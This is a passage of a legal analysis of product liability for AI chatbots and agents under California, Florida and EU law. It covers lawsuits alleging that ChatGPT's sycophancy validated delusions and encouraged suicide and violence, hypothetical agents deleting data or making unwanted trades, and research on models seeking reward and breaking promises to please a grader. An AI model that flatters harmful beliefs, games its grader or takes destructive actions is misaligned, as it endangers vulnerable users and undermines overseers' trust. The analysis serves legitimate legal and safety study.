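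California's "substantial factor" test covers the two fires. The state's supreme court adopted it for negligence claims in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a suit over the drowning of a 12-year-old. Under the standard jury instruction, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. A bereaved family therefore doesn't have to prove that a chatbot was the main reason for a death. But outside cases like the two fires, a factor doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it, so the family must show that a safer chatbot would probably have prevented the death.

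Suppose the sleepless woman whose chatbot congratulated her on a secret mission was injured while acting on her belief. In the invented replay, there was a 76% chance that the defect produced the harmful reply. If a psychiatrist puts the chance that she would have escaped injury without that reply at 60%, the chance that the defect caused the injury is 0.76 × 0.60, or about 46%. In 100 such cases, the safer version would have given a harmful reply anyway in about 24, and the woman would have been injured even without the harmful reply in about 30 more. The defect would have caused the injury in only the other 46, which falls short of "more likely than not". To meet that standard, the psychiatrist's estimate would have to exceed about 66%.

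A claimant who can show only a 46% chance that the defendant caused the harm usually recovers nothing, rather than 46% of the damages. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a case about a late cancer diagnosis, a California appeal court refused damages for the delay that came after the patient's chance of survival had fallen below 50%.

The wording of the question to the jury can also change the result. If jurors considered each link separately, they could find both more likely than not, and the woman would win even though the whole chain is less likely than not. A developer's lawyer will therefore want a single question about the whole chain.

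For agents, the second link is usually easy. If an agent permanently deletes a file, the cause of the loss is clear, and the parties argue about whether a safer agent would have deleted it too. Claims over health advice fall in between. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medicine before she died. Doctors understand the dangers of stopping such a drug, so the second link may depend on ordinary medical evidence. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that bad advice made him delay care until he had a blood clot in his lungs. He would have to show that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the clot.

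### Suicide, prior illness and the user's own fault

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, but California recognises exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeal court said that a negligent defendant could be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse to commit suicide, but not if the person could have controlled the act. A defendant who intended to cause serious distress could be liable whenever that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

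OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to prevent his death, and a general-purpose chatbot has an even weaker connection to its users than a pastor does. But the families mostly accuse ChatGPT of making the deaths more likely, and encouraging a suicide is different from failing to prevent one. A sycophancy claim is therefore stronger here than a claim that the chatbot should have called for help, because it alleges that the product itself added to the danger.

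In the Raine case, OpenAI's answer attributes the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as Futurism quotes it. OpenAI also says he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the chatbot's warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. If he did, that weakens the first link, since a safer model might have responded the same way. An expert could test this by running the disguised messages through the proposed alternative.

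OpenAI says in its filing that Adam's conduct caused the harm "in whole or in part". OpenAI owes nothing if his conduct was the whole cause, and owes a smaller award if it was part of the cause. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), California's supreme court let juries reduce strict liability awards by the injured person's share of fault, so a $1 million award to a user who was 30% at fault becomes $700,000. In Florida, someone more than half at fault has generally recovered nothing since 2023. Jurors normally judge a teenager's fault against what a reasonable person of the same age would do.

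A developer can't escape liability by showing that the user was already fragile, because the law requires a defendant to take an injured person as they are. But the developer owes compensation only for the harm the defect added. If a claimant with bipolar disorder, like Michael Lines, had a manic episode that would have lasted two weeks anyway and the chatbot extended it to six, the developer should pay for the extra four weeks.

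Focal News reports that the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT raised existential ideas without being asked after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. His father says the family had not been worried. If the logs and medical records show no earlier crisis, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that Mathias would have died anyway. His father also says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. That count is good evidence of what the conversations were about, but it can't show what effect they had on him.

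### Clinical evidence on delusions and self-harm

Courts usually ask both whether a product can cause an illness and whether it did so in the case before them. Research on chatbots has produced only a tentative answer to the first question.

*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs showed the chatbot encouraging the belief. She recovered after hospital treatment but relapsed three months later. The logs make this case better evidence than most press accounts, but she had also been sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants, and either could have contributed to the psychosis.

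Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients in one Danish region. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most commonly by worsening their delusions. The true number could be much higher, because psychiatric staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Some patients may have used chatbots more because they were becoming ill.

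Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week experiment in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT. At the end, those who had used it most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The experiment did not measure psychosis.

Some evidence on self-harm favours developers. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 of whom said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and relied on self-reports, so it doesn't show that companion apps save lives overall. But it gives OpenAI a reason to object if a claimant's expert counts only the deaths.

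In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. The estimate helps claimants show that such conversations are foreseeable, but it also means some users will die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. Claimants therefore need evidence about the particular person, such as a change in behaviour that follows a change in the chatbot's replies, or a plan that the chatbot mentioned first.

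No published study shows how much sycophantic replies raise the risk of psychosis or suicide. Until one does, the 60% in the example above is a psychiatrist's judgement about one patient, and the other side's psychiatrist will give a different number.

### The Soelberg suits

When a user harms someone else, the causal chain also includes a crime. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in San Francisco Superior Court that December, claiming that OpenAI's product "validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother" (Fortune, 2025). Later that month, Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court over his suicide.

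The federal complaint is written to meet the but-for test. It alleges the deaths "would not have occurred but for" Soelberg's "relationship" with ChatGPT, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. But it also says he was "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world the chatbot built. The estate presumably means he was vulnerable, which is no defence for OpenAI. However, OpenAI could use the same words to argue that he would have become violent without ChatGPT. It could also point to his 2018 divorce and his struggles with alcohol, which are both in the complaint, according to The Answer San Diego.

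OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case because the state suit covered the same events. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions and violence toward others is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's by encouraging self-harm. The warning claims could also differ, since OpenAI might have known about one risk but not the other.

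Seeborg decided only that both suits could go ahead. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective or caused either death. The state court also does not appear to have ruled on causation in the Adams case.

In California, a later crime breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant proves that it was a "superseding" cause. The defendant must show that the crime was extraordinary, that it had no reason to expect the crime, and that the harm was different in kind from any it could have expected. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. If a jury accepts that, violence against her is hard to call extraordinary. OpenAI's better argument is that very few of its users kill anyone, so it had no reason to expect this killing.

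The killer's guilt can still reduce what the victim's family receives. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a man attacked in a bar's car park sued the bar for poor security. The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the bar and 5% to the victim, and an appeal court held that the bar owed only its share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a jury divided the fault for Adams's death in the same way, OpenAI would owe 20% of those damages but could still owe the full financial losses.

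### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty, according to Martin of the Associated Press. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026. News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026) reports that Ikner allegedly spent months talking to ChatGPT. A wounded survivor filed a second federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

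Joshi alleges in her complaint that ChatGPT's "unsafe product conditions" were "a substantial factor in causing the harm" (quoted in CyberScoop). Her lawyers allege that ChatGPT could not or would not push back hard enough against Ikner (News From The States), which is close to accusing it of sycophancy. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were publicly available and did not encourage harm (Fortune, 2026).

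If OpenAI's description is accurate, it is a strong defense against any claim based only on the information ChatGPT provided, because a gunman who could have found the same facts with a search engine would probably have gone ahead without ChatGPT. It is a much weaker defense against a claim that ChatGPT strengthened his delusions or resolve, because a search engine doesn't do that.

The estate's other proposal, that a person should have reviewed the conversations, requires proving more steps than a claim that the model should have refused to help. If there was an 80% chance that the system would have flagged the conversations, a 70% chance that the reviewer would then have called the police, and a 60% chance that the police would then have prevented the attack, the chance that review would have prevented it is only about 34%.

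OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the widow's suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). California has required therapists to protect identifiable victims from dangerous patients since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), but in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991) a Florida appeal court refused to impose a duty to warn even on a psychiatrist. *Boynton* supports OpenAI on the duty to warn outsiders but matters less to the design claim, which concerns what ChatGPT told its user. The widow answered in October that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion, so neither Florida suit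 has produced a decision on causation.

If the widow wins, Florida law may be more favorable to her than California law would be. Florida's Supreme Court held in 1997 that a business sued for poor security after a shooting in its car park could not reduce its share of the damages by blaming the gunman. Florida's legislature changed that rule in 2023 for property owners, but not for manufacturers.

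### Purely financial loss in the United States

Under the economic loss rule, the claimant in an American product liability case must have suffered an injury or damage to property other than the defective product itself. In *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), a man bought a truck for his haulage business, and it bounced so badly that he could not use it normally. California's supreme court said that strict liability did not cover his lost profits, but he won because the maker had given him a warranty. The court thought that buyers and sellers should settle by contract how well a product must perform, while tort law deals with physical danger.

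Suppose a company tells its trading agent to buy 1,000 shares at $50, but the agent buys 10,000 because it has learned the wrong goal. The price falls by $10, and the company loses $90,000 on the shares it didn't want. The agent may be plainly defective, but it hasn't damaged any property, so the company must rely on its contract with the developer. Such contracts often limit compensation to roughly what the customer paid for the service.

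Deleted data is harder to classify. A company in PocketOS's position can argue that its database was separate property and that the agent destroyed it. The developer can reply that data is only information, and that the computer holding it still works. In 2003 a California appeals court held that a lost database was not a "direct physical loss" under an insurance policy. That decision depended on the policy's wording, but a developer would cite it. A company that spends $20,000 restoring its records and loses $80,000 in sales might recover the whole $100,000 if the data counts as property, but nothing in tort if it doesn't.

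The economic loss rule can apply even to a bystander who has no contract under which to claim. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes, and nearby businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover those losses in negligence. An online shop that loses a day's sales because someone else's AI agent disrupted its payment company would face the same obstacle.

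A sycophancy claim depends on whether mental illness counts as an injury. A psychotic episode that requires hospital treatment has a good chance of qualifying, especially if the person was also physically hurt. Courts are much more reluctant to compensate distress alone.

### Damage under Article 6

Article 6 of the European Union directive lists three kinds of damage that can be compensated: death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health; damage to property; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Compensation covers all material losses resulting from this damage, such as medical bills and lost income. Payment for pain and suffering depends on national law.

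Under the recitals, psychological damage must be medically certified, affect the person's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. Courts can consult the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. A psychotic episode would qualify. It is doubtful that dependence on a chatbot would, because the classification lists gambling and gaming disorders but has no separate entry for chatbot dependence. A dependent user who develops depression could claim for the depression if the chatbot caused it.

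The rule on data was written with deleted files in mind, and it fits claims about AI agents used at home. If an agent deletes a family's wedding videos, the family can claim the cost of recovering them. But if the family can restore them from a backup for free, there is no material loss.

Even partly professional use rules out compensation for data, but other property is still covered if it is also used privately. Suppose a photographer keeps family pictures and clients' pictures on a laptop, and a defective agent makes it overheat and fail. The laptop is covered because she also uses it privately, and so are the family pictures. The clients' pictures aren't covered, and neither is a picture that she keeps for her family but also shows in her portfolio.

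The Directive is stricter on manufacturers than California law is when a third party's crime contributes to the harm. According to its recitals, a third party's contribution to the damage should not reduce the manufacturer's liability, although the injured person's own negligence can. If Adams had lived in Germany and the Directive had applied, her son's crime should not have reduced OpenAI's liability. Her family would still have had to show that the defect was a cause of her death, though the Directive's presumptions might have helped. Whether relatives could also claim for their own losses would depend on national law.

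### Losses that neither system covers

Experiments show that sycophancy makes people more certain they are right and less willing to apologise, but courts do not award damages for a prolonged quarrel. Courts do compensate injuries such as psychosis and death, but their link to sycophancy is the hardest to prove. With AI agents, it is often easy to prove what the agent did but hard to fit the resulting loss into a category of harm that courts compensate.

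The table assumes that the claimant has already proved a defect and both links.

| Invented loss | US strict product liability | The Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotic episode treated in hospital | Probably covered | Covered |
| Dependence without a diagnosed illness | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Savings lost in a business that a chatbot praised | Not covered | Not covered |
| Family photographs deleted by an agent | Depends on whether data is property | Covered, unless the family can restore them free |
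| Company records deleted by an agent | Depends on whether data is property | Not covered |
| Unwanted trade by a company's agent | Not covered | Not covered |

Purely financial loss may be the most common serious harm from sycophancy. Someone who gives up a job and spends $60,000 on a hopeless idea that a chatbot called brilliant has lost only money. A European court would treat this as pure economic loss, which, under the recitals, should not trigger liability by itself. The person might have a claim for misrepresentation or under consumer law, but would need to identify a misleading statement by the developer. A chatbot's opinion of a business plan may not qualify.

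States can pursue some of the remaining harms without proving an individual injury. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT has caused users to lose critical thinking skills and exposed professionals to public humiliation. Florida's consumer law lets the state seek penalties for the alleged deception, but the money would go to the state, not to those users.

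## The defence that the failure could not have been known or prevented

Under Article 11 of the European Union directive, a manufacturer whose defective product has injured someone escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect in time. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. It might seem to suit developers of learned systems, which often behave in ways their developers did not expect.

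The 1985 directive already contained the defence but let governments exclude it. Luxembourg and Finland did so for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research foundation, studied the defence for the European Commission under a 2002 contract and described its use as "still rather limited".

Article 18 lets states keep their existing exclusions of the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state can also introduce a new exclusion, but only for specific categories of product, with a public-interest reason, and after waiting up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government worried about companion chatbots could try to exclude the defence for them on public health grounds, but an exclusion for all software would be much harder to justify.

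### What the most advanced knowledge could reveal

The standard comes from the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). A British statute excused a producer if makers of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence. It lost because it could not cite a British judgment that had read the statute that way, but the court explained what the directive required. The relevant knowledge includes the most advanced in any field, provided it was accessible when the producer supplied the product. The industry's usual practice and the producer's own knowledge do not matter.

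Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence* describes two examples the court's Advocate General used to illustrate accessibility. A study by an American university in an international English-language journal is accessible, but similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a journal that doesn't circulate outside the region, may not be.

Most published research on AI safety is free, online and in English, so a developer in Lisbon can't defend itself by saying that its engineers never came across the CoinRun paper. A rival company's unpublished test results are the nearest modern equivalent of the Manchurian journal. If the developer's own unpublished tests had revealed the failure, it could hardly prove that nobody was able to discover it.

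The Directive also changes the relevant date. Under the 1985 law, only knowledge at the time of supply counted. Article 11 adds the period when the product is still under the manufacturer's control, which for a hosted model lasts as long as the service does. The text joins the two periods with "or", so a developer might try to rely on the earlier one, but recital 52 mentions only the period of control. If researchers publish a test for some failure in March 2028, a developer still running an old model probably can't use the defence for an injury the failure causes that June.

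### The state of the art in American law

American law has no single equivalent. Under the third Restatement, a design or warning claim fails unless the claimant shows that the risk was foreseeable. According to the Restatement's commentary, experts can generally know the physical risks of mechanical products, but there is no liability for unforeseeable harms such as the body's reaction to a new drug. A language model is software built by engineers, which favours the comparison with mechanical products, but people learn how it behaves mainly by trying it out, as they do with a drug.

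Jurors in California judge a design with hindsight, so proving that a risk was unknown helps a developer less. The developer can still use evidence of the state of the art, because the standard jury instruction lists the feasibility of a safer design at the time of manufacture as a factor. A Florida statute requires jurors in design cases to consider scientific and technical knowledge at the time of manufacture, not at the time of the injury. For warning claims, California requires that the risk was known or knowable. New Jersey's supreme court did not require this in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), where it barred asbestos manufacturers from arguing that the danger had been undiscoverable. Two years later, it largely confined that decision to its facts.

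"State of the art" can mean either what most companies do or what the best available knowledge allows, and a developer will prefer the first meaning. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the federal appeals court still held the owners responsible, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, a developer can't prove it was careful by showing that its competitors also released models without testing them for sycophancy.

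### The class of failure or the particular instance

Researchers described goal misgeneralization years ago, but a particular agent's wrong goal may have gone unnoticed until the agent did damage. Whether the defence succeeds can depend on whether the court considers knowledge of the general problem or of that agent's specific goal.

Two European judgments support claimants. In one, from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (1995), a refilled mineral-water bottle exploded and injured a nine-year-old girl's eye. The lower court had found that no inspection system could catch every hairline crack. The BGH still refused the defence, because the danger of such bottles had "long been recognised". It added that the defence covers only dangers in a product's design, not faults that slip through production. An AI developer could therefore in principle use the defence for a flaw that follows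 from the training plan, but probably not for an engineer's mistake during the training run.

*A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judgment reprinted in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products. Roughly one bag in 100 carried the virus. The authorities knew of the risk but said that, for part of the period, they could not tell which bags were infected. Mr Justice Burton held that the defect was "clearly generic". Once producers know of a danger, they supply the product at their own risk, even if they can't detect it in a particular bag.

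On this reasoning, a developer that knows agents can learn the wrong goal can't escape liability just by showing that it failed to find the wrong goal in a particular agent. The rule makes practical sense because almost every misgeneralized goal is new in its details, so a defence that depended on those details would succeed in nearly every case.

A developer can answer that the blood authorities knew much more. They knew which disease the bags could carry and roughly how often, whereas an agent's developer may not know what unintended goal the agent has learned or how often it will act on it. The developer is more like a blood service that knows blood can transmit viruses and then encounters one new to science. Few people would call that virus a known defect. If a general expectation of trouble were enough to defeat the defence, no maker of a complex machine could use it, since everybody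 knows that such machines fail in unexpected ways. Article 11 also refers to whether "the defectiveness" could be discovered, which seems to mean a particular flaw.

A court could avoid both extremes by considering what the available knowledge would have let the developer do.

| Description of the danger | Available since | What a developer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Complex software can fail in unexpected ways | Long before language models | Very little that is specific |
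| An agent can learn a stand-in goal that matched the intended one in every training case | 2021 at the latest | Vary the training, test with the two goals separated, restrict permanent actions |
| An agent trained to free space may delete the largest files | After the first accident | Add exercises with large, valuable files |

The level in the middle row seems fairest. It is specific enough to suggest precautions, and a developer that took none of them can't reasonably complain that it didn't know the exact details of the failure. A developer that varied its training, ran the tests and still missed an unusual goal would have a more sympathetic case, but it would still lose under Burton's reasoning.

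American negligence law divides the question of foreseeability between judge and jury. In *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), the Supreme Court of California said that a judge deciding whether a duty exists considers whether the general kind of conduct is likely enough to cause the general kind of harm. The jury then considers whether the harm was foreseeable on the specific facts when it decides whether the defendant was careful. A developer would therefore have trouble getting a judge to dismiss a claim over a misgeneralized goal as unforeseeable, but it could still persuade a jury that the particular failure was.

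The debate matters much less for sycophancy, where the class and the instance are almost the same. The tendency is well known, takes a familiar form and can be measured with published tests. Article 11 concerns whether the defect was discoverable, so a developer that could have discovered the sycophancy might not be excused by arguing that nobody knew it could worsen psychosis.

### Predicting what training will teach

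Research on training, including work on reward-seeking, is also changing what a developer can discover. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which a model can do without any notion of a reward. A reward-seeker reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly. It may behave perfectly, for example by deciding not to fake a test result because a grader would probably notice.

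If the grader was right in every training case, a model that learned to please the grader instead of doing the task has misgeneralized, but this won't show in its training score.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example of behaviour to imitate. The researchers used documents instead of a prompt because a capable model might recognise a prompt as a test.

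Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers ran this experiment on an early and a late snapshot from a training run of OpenAI's o3, which had not had safety training.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
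| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of promise-breaking in the early snapshot and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. The team found a similar trend in harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, when it averaged results from 14 coding evaluations. It also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to reward-hack. This version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

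To check the method, the researchers also trained models to please a known party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. But Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the coding tasks they tested, and the snapshots were not products for sale. The trend also may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

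Citing the failed replication as proof that reward-seeking is unpredictable would probably not help a developer under Article 11, because the replication shows that an outsider on a training course could run the test. A European court could treat reward-seeking in a coding agent as discoverable from July 2026, whatever the test found for a given model.

Other researchers are trying to predict traits from the training itself. One attempt is the framework for measuring training pressures that van der Weij and colleagues published through Apollo Research in December 2026. Another, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

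change in a trait's share = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*,

where *z* is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, *w* is how strongly training reinforces that attempt, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two go together.

Suppose a coding model takes a shortcut in 20% of its attempts. Shortcuts pass the grader 90% of the time and other attempts 60% of the time, and training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success. The average success rate is 66%, and the covariance between taking the shortcut and passing is 0.18 − 0.66 × 0.20 = 0.048. The shortcut's share therefore rises by 0.048/0.66, or about 7 points, to 27%. After two more rounds it is about 46%, although nobody intended to reward shortcuts. In experiments on small language models, the equation closely matched the spread of artificial traits. A trait that no attempt displayed could not spread, even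 if it would have scored well.

This helps a claimant who can name the trait. For example, a developer could have measured early in training how often flattery coincided with high reward, and estimated how flattery would change as training continued. This helps a claimant much less when the goal was unknown, because a developer has to think of a trait before measuring it.

The framework from van der Weij and colleagues also predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reached the same hypothesis with a toy mathematical model. This is a problem for claimants because more varied training is the obvious alternative design for goal misgeneralization. A developer could argue that it would have replaced a narrow wrong goal with a more general wrong goal. But the developer would then also be admitting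 that it could foresee reward-seeking from the varied training it did use.

### Failures that developers foresee but can't prevent

Developers often say that they know about a failure and are working on it, but that no reliable remedy exists yet. The development risk defence doesn't cover this, because it excuses only a maker that could not discover the defect. A maker that knows of a defect but can't remove it is in the same position as the blood authorities, which were held liable.

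Such a maker can still argue that the product isn't defective. Burton accepted that a product with a known risk might still be as safe as people are entitled to expect if the public fully understood and accepted the risk, as with the side effects of some drugs. He refused to consider whether the producer could have avoided the danger. English judges in two later hip-implant cases disagreed with him on that, and the Court of Justice may have to decide the point under the new Directive.

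American law favours the maker more. In a state that follows the third Restatement, a claimant who can't show a reasonable alternative design usually loses, however well the company understood the danger. The commentary to section 402A also protects "unavoidably unsafe" products that come with proper warnings. Its example is the rabies vaccine, which could cause serious injuries but treated a disease that is almost always fatal. A chatbot that mostly helps with emails and recipes has a weak claim to the same protection. In California, the developer would have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

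Holding a developer liable for a risk that nobody can remove in effect charges it for releasing the product at all, and a product with a small unavoidable risk can still do far more good than harm. That is a fair argument for excusing the developer, but the product's benefits are also why the developer can afford to compensate victims. Suppose an agent destroys $20,000 worth of property once in every 100,000 tasks. Covering that loss costs 20 cents per task. If customers would pay the extra 20 cents, the developer can compensate the victims and stay in business; otherwise, the agent may not be worth its accidents. A developer can't do this calculation for a danger that nobody knows about, so an excuse makes more sense there than for a known danger that remains unsolved.

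Claims that a failure can't be prevented also need checking. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including sycophancy and deception. Each attempt trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. A developer will now find it harder to argue that nothing could be done about sycophancy. But the agents worked on failures that public benchmarks already measure, so the result is only weak evidence that a developer could prevent a model from learning a wrong goal that nobody has identified.

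Even when no one can fix a model, limiting what it is allowed to do may prevent the injury. A court should therefore ask for proof that the injury was unavoidable in the product as a whole, not just in the model.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. For example, neither the developer nor the owner of a server-cleaning agent could defend themselves by saying that the agent acted on its own.

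AB 316 leaves other defences in place, so a defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or blame another person or company. The line between barred and permitted defences is hard to draw because both can rest on much the same facts. A defendant can't rely on the claim that the agent decided to delete the invoices, but may be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. Mukherjee and Chang describe AI's autonomy as a shield because it obscures the foreseeability on which older legal rules depend. AB 316 bars autonomy as an excuse in itself, but defendants keep much of this protection in negligence and warning claims. The protection matters less in strict liability claims over design, where California jurors can use hindsight.

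AB 316 doesn't make AI a product, create a new duty or relieve claimants of proving a defect. OpenAI could also dispute whether it governs suits over deaths in 2025, because California statutes normally apply only to events after they take effect unless the legislature provides otherwise.

### Misuse and the terms of use

In its answer in the Raine case, OpenAI instead relies on the user's conduct. It alleges misuse in general and cites terms that require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibit users from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. It also cites a clause telling users not to rely on the chatbot's output as their only source of truth. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the Raines, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

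In California, misuse is a complete defence only if the defendant proves that the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse can at most reduce the award. A written ban on a particular use is poor evidence that the company never expected that use, since companies rarely ban uses they have not thought of. The ban can still help a developer show that the user was partly at fault, especially if the user read it and deliberately got around a safeguard.

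Terms of use can't remove strict liability for physical injury. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), a driver crashed when the brakes of his new car failed, and the dealer relied on a contract that limited its responsibility. The Supreme Court of California held that the contract did not limit the dealer's strict liability. Under California law, minors can also cancel most contracts, and their family or estate can do so if they die. American courts do usually enforce clauses that limit compensation for financial loss in contracts between companies.

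European law is stricter because Article 15 of the Directive bars any contract term that limits or excludes liability towards the injured person. A court can still reduce compensation if that person was careless. The recitals give the example of failing to install a safety update, which will rarely apply to users of a hosted chatbot.

The misuse defence fits some sycophancy cases badly. A user who hides the purpose of a request has arguably deceived the chatbot, but one who keeps repeating a sincere delusion until the chatbot agrees has not, and giving way to such pressure is the defect that the claimant alleges. With agents, the defence is more plausible when a customer switches off an approval step that the instructions required, though not against a claim by an injured bystander.
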